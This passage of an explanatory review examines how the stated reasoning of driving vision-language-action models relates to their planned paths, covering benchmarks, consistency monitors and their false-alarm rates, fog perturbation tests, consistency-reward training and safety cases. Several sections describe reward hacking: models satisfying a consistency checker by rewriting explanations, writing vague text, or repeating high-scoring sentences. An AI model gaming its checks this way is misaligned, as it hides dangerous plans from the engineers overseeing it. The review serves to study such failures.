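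A high score means that the model's reasoning steps resemble the corrected reference steps. Ishaq and colleagues call one of their measures faithfulness, but comparing two texts cannot show how a model reached its answer. GPT-4o also drafted the reference steps, graded the results and was one of the models tested. Its reasoning scored 72.5 out of 100, higher than six of the seven other models, and some of that score may be due to its writing style being similar to that of the reference steps.

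Across the eight models, the published reasoning scores correlate with final-answer accuracy at 0.88. But the same annotators supplied both the reference reasoning steps and the correct answers, so a model that agrees with them on one will tend to agree on the other. In one published example, the annotators' answer is to maintain speed, and a weaker model is marked wrong for recommending more caution. None of the models drove, so the benchmark doesn't measure which answer would have led to fewer crashes.

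*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates answers and reasoning separately. A model writes its reasoning and then chooses from fixed options, such as slowing down or changing lanes. Software compares the choice with a label agreed on by two experienced drivers, or chosen by a third person when they disagreed. The reasoning gets no score, but people or a trained classifier tag it with any of nine kinds of error, such as an invented object, an overlooked turn signal or a conclusion that breaks traffic rules. Some right answers came with faulty reasoning, though the paper does not give a rate.

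The classifier's tags only roughly agree with human tags. On 480 pieces of reasoning, the two matched exactly in 65 percent of cases and not at all in 22 percent. The classifier also receives the right answer, so a car could not use it on the road, and its tags may partly reflect whether the model answered correctly.

Understanding the scene did not reliably lead to a good decision either. Tang and colleagues calculated the correlations between two versions of Qwen2.5-VL's success on different tasks, such as naming the most important object and choosing the best action. Most were between −0.2 and 0.2. Even the decisions in this test were based on a single photograph, with no record of what would have happened next.

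### Objects that matter now and objects that could

Graders also have to decide which objects a good reason should mention. For CausalDriveBench, the benchmark with imagined changes to a scene, Chembu and colleagues sorted objects by their effect on the car. In their example, the car is at an intersection with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked car on the right shoulder. The light is active because it is the reason the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is dormant because they do not affect the car now but would if they stepped into the crosswalk. The parked car is a distractor because it is visible but has no plausible effect.

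The definition of an active object is a thought experiment about removal. Let *G* be the last two seconds of the scene, *G*₋ₓ the same two seconds without object *X*, and *S* the car's resulting speed, acceleration and change of heading. Then

*X* is active if *S*(*G*) ≠ *S*(*G*₋ₓ).

An inactive object is dormant if a single realistic action of its own could make it active within half a second. All other visible objects are distractors. A pedestrian standing near the crosswalk and facing away is not dormant, since nothing suggests they will step out. A cautious driver might still slow for that person, and a grader who followed the labels strictly would mark that reason for slowing as wrong.

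Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels for each scene, and people corrected the labels in 46 percent of the scenes. Chembu and colleagues then wrote 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. For 1,000 of the imagined changes, they constructed a reference trajectory that avoids collisions and stays on the road. They tested ten driving VLAs and three general VLMs. The best model answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, and four models scored below the 45.8 percent expected from guessing. Replies that the software could not parse counted as wrong, which may partly explain the lowest scores.

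Two language models also graded the reasoning from 0 to 2. The table shows five of the 13 models, with their average displacement error from the recorded human path over three seconds.

| Model | Causal questions answered correctly | Reasoning grade | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 1.19 | 1.79 m |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 62.9% | 1.19 | 7.71 m |
| ORION | 57.3% | 0.19 | 8.10 m |
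| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 1.12 | 0.68 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 0.71 | 1.31 m |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and displacement error was −0.1, where a negative number means that models with more correct answers planned slightly more accurate paths. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled, but 13 models are too few to establish this. The usual 95 percent interval for a correlation *r* among *n* models is

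tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3)),

which here runs from −0.62 to 0.48. The true relationship could therefore be fairly strong in either direction.

The reasoning grades correlate with displacement error more strongly than the answers do, at −0.49, although chance could explain a correlation this strong. Much of it comes from ORION, which had both the worst reasoning grade and the largest error. ORION's developers trained it on simulated driving, so real nuScenes footage may have put it at a disadvantage. Without ORION, the correlation is about −0.2 for both the answers and the reasoning grades.

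The models also differ in how they produce paths. Some have a component built to output positions, while others write the coordinates as text, which Chembu and colleagues found much less accurate. A general VLM can therefore understand a scene well and still plan a poor path because it writes coordinates inaccurately.

The answers are more directly comparable with the paths that models planned for imagined changes, such as a light turning red. For changes to what happens next, models with more correct answers had slightly larger path errors, but the correlation of 0.30 is also too weak to distinguish from chance. Each imagined change had only one reference path, so a model that stopped safely in a different place would still have a large error.

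### 150 plans from Alpamayo 1.5

Yu and colleagues asked people to judge directly whether a plan was dangerous. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, and collected 150 pairs of stated reasoning and planned trajectory, which they call DriveAlignBench. They chose the scenes for variety, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary driving.

Annotators first judged the reasoning without seeing the trajectory. They counted it as reliable if it was grounded in the scene, recommended a safe manoeuvre and gave facts that justified that manoeuvre. Fifty texts, a third of the total, failed. Of these, 43 described something the images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Seven recommended an unsafe manoeuvre, and six were incoherent. Some texts failed in two ways.

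The reasoning was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. An average grade over ordinary driving would therefore hide weaknesses in some of the manoeuvres that most need good judgement.

Annotators then judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard and, for the 100 reliable texts, whether the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre.

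| Stated reasoning and path | Plans | Unsafe plans | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable reasoning, consistent path | 74 | 2 | 3% |
| Reliable reasoning, inconsistent path | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| Unreliable reasoning | 50 | 8 | 16% |

If consistency were unrelated to safety, at least seven of the nine unsafe plans would fall in the inconsistent group only about once in a thousand times. The size of the effect is much less certain, with 95 percent intervals for the share of unsafe plans of about 14 to 46 percent in the inconsistent group and 1 to 9 percent in the consistent group. One annotator labelled most of the plans for both consistency and safety, so noticing an inconsistency may have influenced the safety judgement.

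Unreliable reasoning was a weaker predictor of unsafe plans. Of the plans with unreliable reasoning, 16 percent were unsafe, compared with 9 percent of those with reliable reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model may give a bad reason for an ordinary manoeuvre, such as keeping its distance from a vehicle in the wrong lane, and still drive safely.

The stronger result for inconsistency is partly due to how Yu and colleagues selected the texts. Annotators had already confirmed that each reliable text recommended a safe manoeuvre, so a path that followed it was likely to be safe. On the road, nobody would have checked the text first, and a path that departs from a bad instruction may be safer. Eight of the 17 unsafe plans came with unreliable reasoning.

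### Measuring the path against the lane

To check consistency automatically, Yu and colleagues used a detailed map to separate the car's manoeuvres from the bends in the road. Their software lists the routes that the car could follow from its current position and measures how far each planned point lies from the centre of each route. If *e*ₖ,ⱼ is the distance of point *k* from route *j*, the software picks the route that minimises

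Σₖ *e*ₖ,ⱼ².

It then gives a language model the stated reasoning, the planned positions and speeds, and the car's changing distance from the centre of the lane. The language model rates how well the plan matches the reasoning from 1 to 5, and the monitor flags any plan that scores 1 or 2. For the nudge that seemed to go 6.58 metres the wrong way, the lane measurements show the car moving from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left, which matches the stated reasoning.

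With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this lane-aware monitor found 21 of the 26 inconsistent plans and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent ones. When the same judge received only the raw positions and speeds, it found 18 and wrongly flagged 15. Some errors remained because the monitor had no measurements of other road users. For example, one judge rejected a plan to keep a distance from the car ahead because the trajectory accelerated slightly, although annotators considered the plan consistent and safe.

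Yu and colleagues also tested monitors that ignore the text. SelfOracle raises an alarm when the camera images look unlike those it has learned to reconstruct. Another raises an alarm when any road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. The table shows how many unsafe plans each monitor flagged among the 100 with reliable reasoning and in a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes.

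| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Unsafe plans flagged in hazardous scenes (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Raw positions, Opus 5.5 | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Fixed phrases and rules | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| SelfOracle, better version | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Two-second gap | 4 | 33 | 4 |

The lane-aware monitor did best on the first nine unsafe plans, but lane measurements gave no advantage in the hazardous scenes. Yu and colleagues describe the two monitors without text as simple reference points and think stronger ones might do better. Neither monitor had a lane map. A fairer test of the text's value would have the same judge decide whether the plan looked dangerous from the same path and lane measurements, without the stated reasoning.

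In the main set, 2 of the 9 unsafe plans matched their text perfectly, as did 5 of the 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes. For example, a car might slow for a pedestrian, as its text described, but too late to stop in time. Even a perfect consistency monitor would raise no alarm, because the text and the path would agree.

### One real alarm in 2,700

In the main set, 78 percent of unsafe plans and 21 percent of safe ones were inconsistent. The check looks useful there because 9 percent of the plans were unsafe. Dangerous plans should be much rarer on the road. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is unsafe and that the two percentages stay the same. By Bayes' rule,

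P(unsafe | inconsistent) = (0.0001 × 0.78) / (0.0001 × 0.78 + 0.9999 × 0.21) ≈ 0.00037.

About one alarm in 2,700 would be for a plan that was actually unsafe. A model that makes ten plans a second would set off about two alarms a second. That is 7,600 alarms an hour, of which about three would be correct. A car that braked at each alarm would hardly move, and sudden unnecessary braking can cause a crash.

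The monitor flagged 21 percent of safe plans in deliberately varied scenes, and the rate may be much lower on an empty motorway. But for one alarm in ten to be real, the monitor could flag only 0.07 percent of safe plans, a rate 300 times lower.

Waiting for a second alarm helps because the model often replaces a bad plan a tenth of a second later. Yu and colleagues tested this on 92 of the plans, with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, as the judge. The published figures imply that requiring two alarms in a row cut the share of consistent plans that the monitor flagged from 24 to 3 percent. But it also cut the share of inconsistent plans flagged from 88 to 60 percent.

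Speed is another obstacle. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to judge a plan with lane measurements, during which a car at 36 km/h travels 37.5 metres. Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities without generating text, took about 0.1 seconds, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 consistent plans. Nobody has yet let these alarms control the car, so it is unknown whether acting on them would prevent crashes.

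False alarms do much less harm in testing, so an alarm rate that would be intolerable in a car can be acceptable for deciding which simulations to review first. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 plans in difficult scenes and 90 are unsafe, as in DriveAlignBench. The check would flag about 261 plans, including 70 of the unsafe ones. Reviewing 261 plans at random would find only about 23 unsafe ones, a third as many for the same effort. The check would still miss 20 unsafe plans.

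### When fog changes the explanation

Another possible warning sign is an explanation that changes when the images get slightly worse. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, with clean images and with eight disturbances, including noise, fog, darkness and glare. In 34 percent of the comparisons, the disturbance changed at least one word of the stated reason. In those comparisons, the path moved by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same.

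These distances are not average shifts of the car. For a clean path with points *p*ₜ and a disturbed path with points *p*′ₜ, the study's measure is

√(Σₜ ‖*p*ₜ − *p*′ₜ‖²).

If all 64 points move by one metre, the result is √64, or 8 metres. The average shift per point was therefore at most 2.7 metres when the reason changed and at most 0.5 metres when it did not. This is consistent with the study's other results, in which even the heaviest noise increased the average displacement error, measured against the human path, only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres.

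Priyadershi and Frtunikj call a path unsafe if its distance from the model's own earlier plan exceeds 5 metres, which is equivalent to moving every point by about 0.6 metres. A changed explanation flagged 65 percent of the paths that were unsafe by this standard, and 83 percent of the flagged paths were unsafe. But the standard doesn't measure danger, so it could count a car as unsafe for slowing down in fog and would count it as safe if it kept following a bad plan.

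The size of the disturbance does not fully explain the ratio of 5.3. Heavy noise changes more explanations than light fog and also moves the path farther, so combining the two would make changed explanations seem to predict larger shifts in the path, even if the text and the path had no direct connection. But in that case the ratio would be close to 1 within each disturbance, and the study's breakdown shows that it is not.

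| Disturbance | Explanations changed | Path movement when the explanation changed, relative to when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 13.5 times |
| Lightest noise | 18.1% | 12.8 times |
| Glare | 31.9% | 7.5 times |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 4.5 times |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 4.1 times |
| Heaviest noise | 52.7% | 2.7 times |

The strength of the fog or noise therefore cannot explain the whole pattern. But the same fog might hide the only vehicle ahead in one scene and just blur distant buildings in another, so its effect on what the model detects still varies within each row. *CausalAgents* (2022), a study of models that forecast how road users will move, shows how to control for this. The models reacted much more when researchers removed all the irrelevant road users than when they removed only as many as there were relevant ones. A similar test of Alpamayo-R1 would compare scenes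 in which the disturbance changed the model's internal representation of the images by the same amount.

The way random numbers were generated may also have contributed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random-number generator before each run, so both runs used the same sequence. But generating text can use up some of that sequence before the action expert's starting values are drawn. If a new explanation is longer or shorter than the old one, the action expert may start from different values and plan a different path, even if the disturbance itself has little effect. If the explanation is unchanged, the starting values stay the same.

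The published figures fit this possibility. When the explanation changed, the path moved by about 23 metres under the heaviest noise and about 21 metres on average under the other disturbances, so the strength of the disturbance made little difference. A switch to a different manoeuvre could also produce this pattern. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by giving the action expert its own fixed random values, or by repeating the clean runs with different random numbers to see how far the path moves.

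The changed words probably account for only a small part of the movement, since in Manalu and colleagues' tests, rewriting Alpamayo-R1's decision moved its path only about half a metre more than a paraphrase did. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call their own result a correlation and suggest that the text and the path may both depend on the same visual information.

A car on the road would have no clean version of a damaged image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing the explanations for consecutive frames and treating a sudden change as a warning if the scene has not changed. This could be worth testing because the wording gave no other sign of trouble, and statements that the lane ahead was clear were just as confident when the images were badly damaged.

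### Ranking plans and ranking models

DriveAlignBench and the fog experiment each compare plans from a single model. Their results give engineers a reason to look first at plans that contradict the text or change suddenly, but they do not show that a model with fewer such plans is safer than another.

Suppose that a monitor flags 20 percent of model A's plans and that 2 percent of the flagged plans and 0.2 percent of the others are unsafe. For model B, it flags only 5 percent, but 10 percent of the flagged plans and 1 percent of the others are unsafe. In both models, a flagged plan is ten times as likely to be unsafe as an unflagged one. Yet the overall rates are

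A: 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.002 = 0.56 percent
B: 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 1.45 percent.

Model B has a quarter as many flags but is more than twice as dangerous.

Differences in writing style could produce such a reversal, because vague reasons contain fewer specific claims for a monitor to contradict. Developers can also improve a model's paths without improving its reasoning, or the reverse. Yu and colleagues cite a human evaluation of Alpamayo models in which reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

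To justify ranking models by their reasoning, researchers would need to grade that reasoning in many models and count the models' collisions in the same closed-loop tests. CausalDriveBench compares several models, but too few to settle the question, and it measures distance from a reference path rather than collisions. DriveAlignBench includes direct judgements of danger, but for only one model. Until a study compares many models using direct measures of danger, reasoning grades are a poor basis for choosing between cars' software.

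## What happens when models are trained to give consistent reasons

Developers also use measures of reasoning as training rewards, and the results provide a different kind of evidence about those measures. If a model that learns to give better reasons also drives better, the measure probably captures something relevant to driving. If the model's score rises but its driving stays the same, that supports the sceptics' claim that process measures lose their value once they become targets.

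When a driving model says it should stop but plans an unsafe path, it can earn a consistency reward by changing either the plan or the explanation. If it changes only the explanation, the car is just as dangerous, and the contradiction that an engineer could have noticed is gone.

### Better paths without better reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first tested an existing model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo, on 200 scenes, comparing the versions from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator viewed each image with the two versions' explanations and judged whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's, separately for sideways position and for distance along the road.

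The later version's sideways position improved most reliably when its explanation was also better. But it also often improved when both explanations were wrong, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier version's explanation. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

Only one annotator made these judgements, and some categories contain few of the 200 scenes. A path can also improve while a correct explanation stays the same, which is no evidence against the explanation. Cases in which the explanation was wrong or got worse are more informative, because the explanation is unlikely to have produced the better path.

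### Five checks from image to path

Foutter and colleagues then trained their own planner with a reward for its reasoning. The planner writes a description of the scene, a justification for what it will do, and a manoeuvre, which is a pair of labels such as "yield" and "lane keeping". It then outputs 24 positions covering six seconds.

The first four checks require the description to fit the image, the justification to follow from the description, the manoeuvre to follow from the justification, and the path to carry out the manoeuvre. A fifth check compares the path directly with the justification. Without it, a model could write that it must brake hard for a pedestrian, choose the label "yield" and then barely slow down.

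The paper includes a short proof of what these checks can establish. It defines a planner as faithful if each step depends only on the step before it, so that the image can affect the path only through the text. In such a planner, everything in a later step comes from an earlier one, and a perfect judge would find all five pairs consistent. A planner that fails a check is therefore not faithful. But a planner that passes them all may still be unfaithful, because it could derive its text and its path from the image independently.

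The first half of the proof also assumes that each step follows the meaning of the previous one. A planner that always turned right after writing "turn left" would depend entirely on its text and still fail the check. ORION drove faster when its inserted text called for a stop, which shows that text can affect a path in a way that contradicts the text's meaning.

The definition is also too strict for safe driving. The planner's 7 speed labels and 11 steering labels combine into 77 possible manoeuvres. None of them includes the distance to the crosswalk, so a planner that used only the labels could not stop in the right place. A good planner has to use the image again when it draws the path, and the practical question is how much the text also contributes.

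### Training with Pinocchio

Since no perfect judge exists, Foutter and colleagues trained a small VLM called Pinocchio to estimate the probability that each pair is consistent. They trained it on 40,000 examples, including the planner's mistakes and explanations they had deliberately corrupted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the examples. On a sample of 100, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the check and excluding ties.

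During reinforcement learning, the planner generated 16 responses to each scene, and training favoured those with the highest reward. If *P*ₑ is Pinocchio's probability that pair *e* is consistent, the reward for a correctly formatted response is, apart from a constant,

−ADE + Σₑ ln *P*ₑ.

If all five probabilities are 0.9, the second term is 5 × ln 0.9, or about −0.5. If one drops to 0.01, the term falls to about −5.0. One obvious contradiction therefore lowers the reward as much as 4.5 metres of additional average error.

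The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. For comparison, they trained other copies with different rewards. They used Gemini to judge the consistency of the results.

| Reward in training | ADE | All five checks passed | Description fits image | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
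| None (supervised training only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Low trajectory error | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Similarity to reference answers | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Low trajectory error and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Training with a reward based only on trajectory error raised consistency by almost 16 percentage points. The descriptions hardly improved, but the paths matched the stated manoeuvres much more often. Better driving can therefore raise consistency scores, which helps explain why the two often improve together.

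Adding Pinocchio raised consistency by another 18 points, but the average displacement error (ADE) was 0.15 metres larger than with the trajectory reward alone. The increase is small, and ADE can rise when a plan is more cautious than the human driver. Still, the result gives no evidence that more consistent reasoning improved ordinary driving.

Most of the gain in consistency also didn't require Pinocchio. A planner trained using a general VLM, which scored each answer's similarity to a reference and was not trained in the five checks, was only four points behind the planner trained with Pinocchio. On scenes from the United States, the gap was 2.4 points.

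The 61.4 percent is hard to interpret because Gemini wrote the explanations that the planner first learned to imitate, supplied Pinocchio's labels and then scored the trained planner. If Gemini tends to miss a certain kind of error, Pinocchio would learn to miss it too, the planner could learn to make that error, and Gemini would still give a high score. The comparison with human annotators doesn't rule this out, because it used examples from before the planner was trained against Pinocchio.

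The published instructions tell Gemini to count a justification as consistent with the path if it is vague and makes no specific claim about the car's motion. A planner could therefore pass more often by writing "proceed with care" instead of "slow down". Foutter and colleagues do not report whether the trained planner's justifications became vaguer. The instructions also tell Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image and leave out the description, so its scores do not cover the step from description to justification that the paper sets out.

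Two other rewards tested the text's influence more directly. The first favoured explanations that made the planner's own path more predictable, and left consistency at 25.0 percent, slightly below its level before reinforcement learning. The second replaced the planner's justification and manoeuvre with those from scenes that called for something different, and favoured responses where the swap made the original path less likely. It produced an error of 4.20 metres and consistency of 43.9 percent, almost the same as training on trajectory error alone.

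That second reward resembles the text-editing tests on Alpamayo and ORION. But the paper reports only consistency, not whether the path came to depend more on the text. It also doesn't run a text-editing test on the planner trained with Pinocchio, so it is unknown whether that planner uses its explanations or has only learned to write ones that match its paths.

### Five scenes out of 66

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most with rare hazards. They had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a vehicle driving the wrong way, to the forward camera image in 66 of the German scenes. Gemini then compared each model's response to the original image with its response to the edited one. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of scenes.

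| Model | Text identified the hazard and a suitable response | Path reacted suitably | Text and path both fitted the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Trained on similarity to references | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Trained on trajectory error | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 |

In the last column, the paper reports 7.6 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5, a 1.6-fold improvement. The difference is two scenes, with five successes against three. If the two models were equally good, their eight successes would still split at least this unevenly more than 70 percent of the time.

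The difference in paths is larger, at 21 scenes against 10, but the two models differ in design and training, so it doesn't show how much Pinocchio contributed. Alpamayo 1.5 also normally uses 16 camera frames, so if only one contained the hazard, the others still showed a clear road. The planner trained on trajectory error is a fairer comparison. It reacted suitably in 16 scenes, and chance could easily explain a difference of five.

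The planner's text and path were also only loosely connected, even after training for consistency. The path was a suitable response to the hazard in 21 scenes, but the text fully identified the hazard in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the car would have responded suitably without the text fully identifying the hazard.

### Matching the manoeuvre to the path

Other developers reward consistency with simple rules instead of a trained critic. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the reward is 1 if the text and path match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise, including when the software cannot identify a decision in the text. NVIDIA tested this on a model with half a billion parameters, adding one reward at a time.

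| Rewards in training | ADE | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning grade | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning grade and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning grade, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row contains some of the best evidence from driving for the sceptics' view. Training on the reasoning grade raised that grade by 45 percent, but the text and path agreed less often and the average error grew slightly. NVIDIA concludes that optimising reasoning quality alone can produce fluent explanations with no causal connection to the action. However, close encounters became less frequent.

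Adding the consistency reward then reduced the error by 12 percent. The combination of the two rewards may explain this improvement. The grader compares the model's text with a reference that describes what the human driver did, and the consistency reward favours paths that match the text. Together, they favour paths that match the human's decision, even without a direct reward for being close to the human's path. In this way, the text can provide useful information during training, whether or not the finished model relies on it when it drives.

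Rewarding consistency did not make these paths safer by NVIDIA's measure. Close encounters rose slightly when NVIDIA added that reward, and fell substantially only with a reward that directly penalised unsafe paths.

It is also unclear how far these gains apply to larger models. NVIDIA repeats the improvements of 45 percent in reasoning and 37 percent in consistency on a model card for Alpamayo 1.5, next to a leftover reminder to update the number for the ten-billion-parameter model. Alpamayo 1.5 responds more consistently than R1 to the meaning of its text, but the rewards may not be the reason, since Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer VLM.

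### Perfect consistency at roadworks

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, isolated the effect of consistency better by making it the only reward apart from a check on the output format. Their model takes images of roadworks and outputs a reason, one of five steering labels and a path of 15 points. Software classifies the path by its average curvature. The model gets full reward if its label matches this classification, half if the two agree on direction but not sharpness, and nothing otherwise.

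Consistency rose from 80.2 to 100 percent. The average error over all 15 points fell from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels, though it grew slightly over the first five and the first ten points. The share of paths that ran into an obstacle fell from 11.5 to 7.0 percent, a decrease of about 90 of the 2,032 test samples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that consistency alone is an effective training signal.

This is the strongest evidence here that a process reward can improve planning, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues ran the experiment with four versions of the training explanations. The collision rate fell with all four, but three of the drops were only 0.9, 1.0 and 2.9 percentage points. The version with the largest drop had started with the highest collision rate, and all four ended between 7.0 and 8.0 percent.

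A model could earn the full reward by always writing "go straight" and drawing a straight line. The lower errors make it unlikely that the model did this, but it possibly shifted slightly towards straight paths. The most common inconsistency before this training was a steering label attached to a straight path, which the model could fix just by changing the label. Jiang and colleagues show how labels and paths compared before the training but not after it, so it is unclear how often the model changed the path instead.

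The reward also doesn't depend on the reason itself. A model that cited the wrong cone, or no cone, would get the same reward if its steering label matched its path.

After training, the consistency check was useless as a warning because every path matched its label, including the 7 percent that ran into an obstacle. Before training, a mismatch might have helped an engineer find some of those paths. This is a reason to keep some process measures out of training.

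### Consistent and wrong

In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with a list of traffic rules. The model fills in fields for hazards, lanes and its intention, then chooses a manoeuvre without drawing a path. If it lists a pedestrian in the car's path, the rules require it to slow down or stop. If it lists no hazard or signal and the lane is free, the rules penalise braking. The training reward and the consistency score both use these rules.

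Their comparisons of training methods show how far consistency and correct decisions can diverge.

| Training of Qwen3-VL | Correct manoeuvres | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No driving-specific training | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Supervised training | 70.7% | 62.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 42.5% | 85.8% |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 97.2% |

The model without driving-specific training was more consistent than the supervised one but chose the right manoeuvre about a quarter as often. The model trained with reinforcement learning but no supervised training followed the rules in 86 percent of complex scenes but chose the wrong manoeuvre in more than half of all scenes. Someone choosing a planner by consistency would have preferred both models to the supervised one.

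The final model scored highest on both consistency and correct manoeuvres. When Yang and colleagues added the reward for following the rules, consistency rose from 71.5 to 97.0 percent and correct manoeuvres rose from 75.6 to 79.3 percent, or 21 more of the 574 test scenes. But this reward also gave credit for correctly identifying the road users and signals. The model's score for that rose from 77.7 to 90.3, so better perception could explain the better decisions.

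Rewarding accurate perception also closes a loophole. A model rewarded only for following the rules could stop listing pedestrians so that it never had to brake for them, or invent one to justify an unnecessary stop. The perception score rose, which is evidence that this model generally did neither.

The learned consistency carried over only partly to new conditions. On six sets of difficult scenes from outside the training data, consistency averaged 85.2 percent, but fell to 78.8 percent when the model had to interpret traffic signs. The model's manoeuvres were correct 65.5 percent of the time on average.

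### Learning what the checker rewards

None of these driving studies directly observed a model exploiting its checker, but none searched thoroughly. *VAGEN* (2025), which trains vision-language agents to act over many turns, found a clear example outside driving. Agents rewarded for their reasoning began to repeat the same high-scoring sentences in situations where those sentences did not fit. In response, the researchers converted the reasoning into specific facts that software could compare with the true situation, and penalised answers that were both repetitive and wrong.

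A driving model can repeat itself in this way even more easily, because a sentence about keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead fits so many scenes. Counting how many different sentences a model writes before and after training would be a simple way to check for such repetition.

Choosing between finished plans with an imperfect checker can also go wrong, even without further training. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot models that proposed several actions at each step. In one example, as the number of candidates increased from 5 to 50, the chosen action's score from the checker kept rising while its true score in an accurate simulator fell. The checker scored actions instead of explanations, but a car that generated many plans and kept the one with the most consistent explanation could run into the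 same problem.

### Little evidence from closed-loop driving

Foutter et al., Jiang et al., and Yang et al. ran no closed-loop tests. *Alpamayo-R1* reports closed-loop results, but they compare a model trained to write reasons with one trained only to plan paths. In 75 simulated scenarios, the model with reasoning left the road in 11 percent, compared with 17 percent for the other model. It had close encounters in 3 percent, compared with 4 percent, a difference of about one scenario. These results concern reasoning in general and do not isolate the effect of the consistency reward.

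An independent test of AutoVLA shows why a single closed-loop number can mislead. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) ran two versions of the model in AlpaSim. The version that wrote out its reasoning caused collisions in 1.7 percent of runs, compared with 5.0 percent for the version that only planned. But it completed its route in only 15 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for the planning-only version. The percentages fit 60 runs each, which would mean one crash for the reasoning version and three for the other. Both versions also often got stuck, which gave them fewer chances to collide.

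NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym, a tool for closed-loop reinforcement learning inside AlpaSim. Developers could use it to train two copies of a planner on the same simulated drives, one with a consistency reward and one without, and compare their collisions and completed routes.

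## What safety cases, regulators and crash investigators ask for

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a car on the road even though researchers have not yet settled how its reasoning relates to its driving. The developer usually presents the evidence in a safety case, an argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results support some steps of the argument, and evidence about how the planner works can support others.

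### A safety case for a car with a VLA planner

Suppose a developer wants to run driverless cars in one city, at up to 50 km/h and in any weather except snow. The top claim of its safety case is that the car is at least as safe under those conditions as a competent and careful human driver. Nobody can check this directly before launch, so the developer divides it into smaller claims.

A good safety case also lists its defeaters, which are reasons a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is genuine. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) included general defeater templates in their template safety arguments for autonomous systems with machine-learned parts. The table outlines a safety case for the imagined car.

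| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car avoids collisions in the situations it will meet | Simulated, track and road tests | Real pedestrians differ from simulated ones, or the tests used an older release |
| The tests vary everything that affects the planner's braking | Experiments that remove pedestrians, other cars or the motion history and measure how the path changes | The planner relies on a combination of cues nobody tried, or the experiments used the teacher model instead of the student in the car |
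| A backup system brakes when the planner fails | Tests with deliberately bad plans | Both systems rely on the same camera and miss the same person |
| The developer will find and repair new faults | Audits, driving records and incident reports | Staff ignore the reports, or a new release skips the tests |

Suppose the car handles 300,000 simulated encounters with pedestrians without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, it fails in at most one encounter in 100,000. If a car on the road has one encounter every 10,000 miles, that means at most one failure per billion miles. But suppose one real encounter in 1,000 involves a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, the simulator contains no such pedestrians, and the planner never brakes for them. The car would then fail once every 10 million miles, which is 100 times the maximum rate calculated from the tests.

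Process evidence can reveal this kind of defeater before launch. If engineers erase parts of the image and find that the planner brakes only when it can see a person's legs, they know to test the planner on pedestrians whose legs are hidden behind a bicycle.

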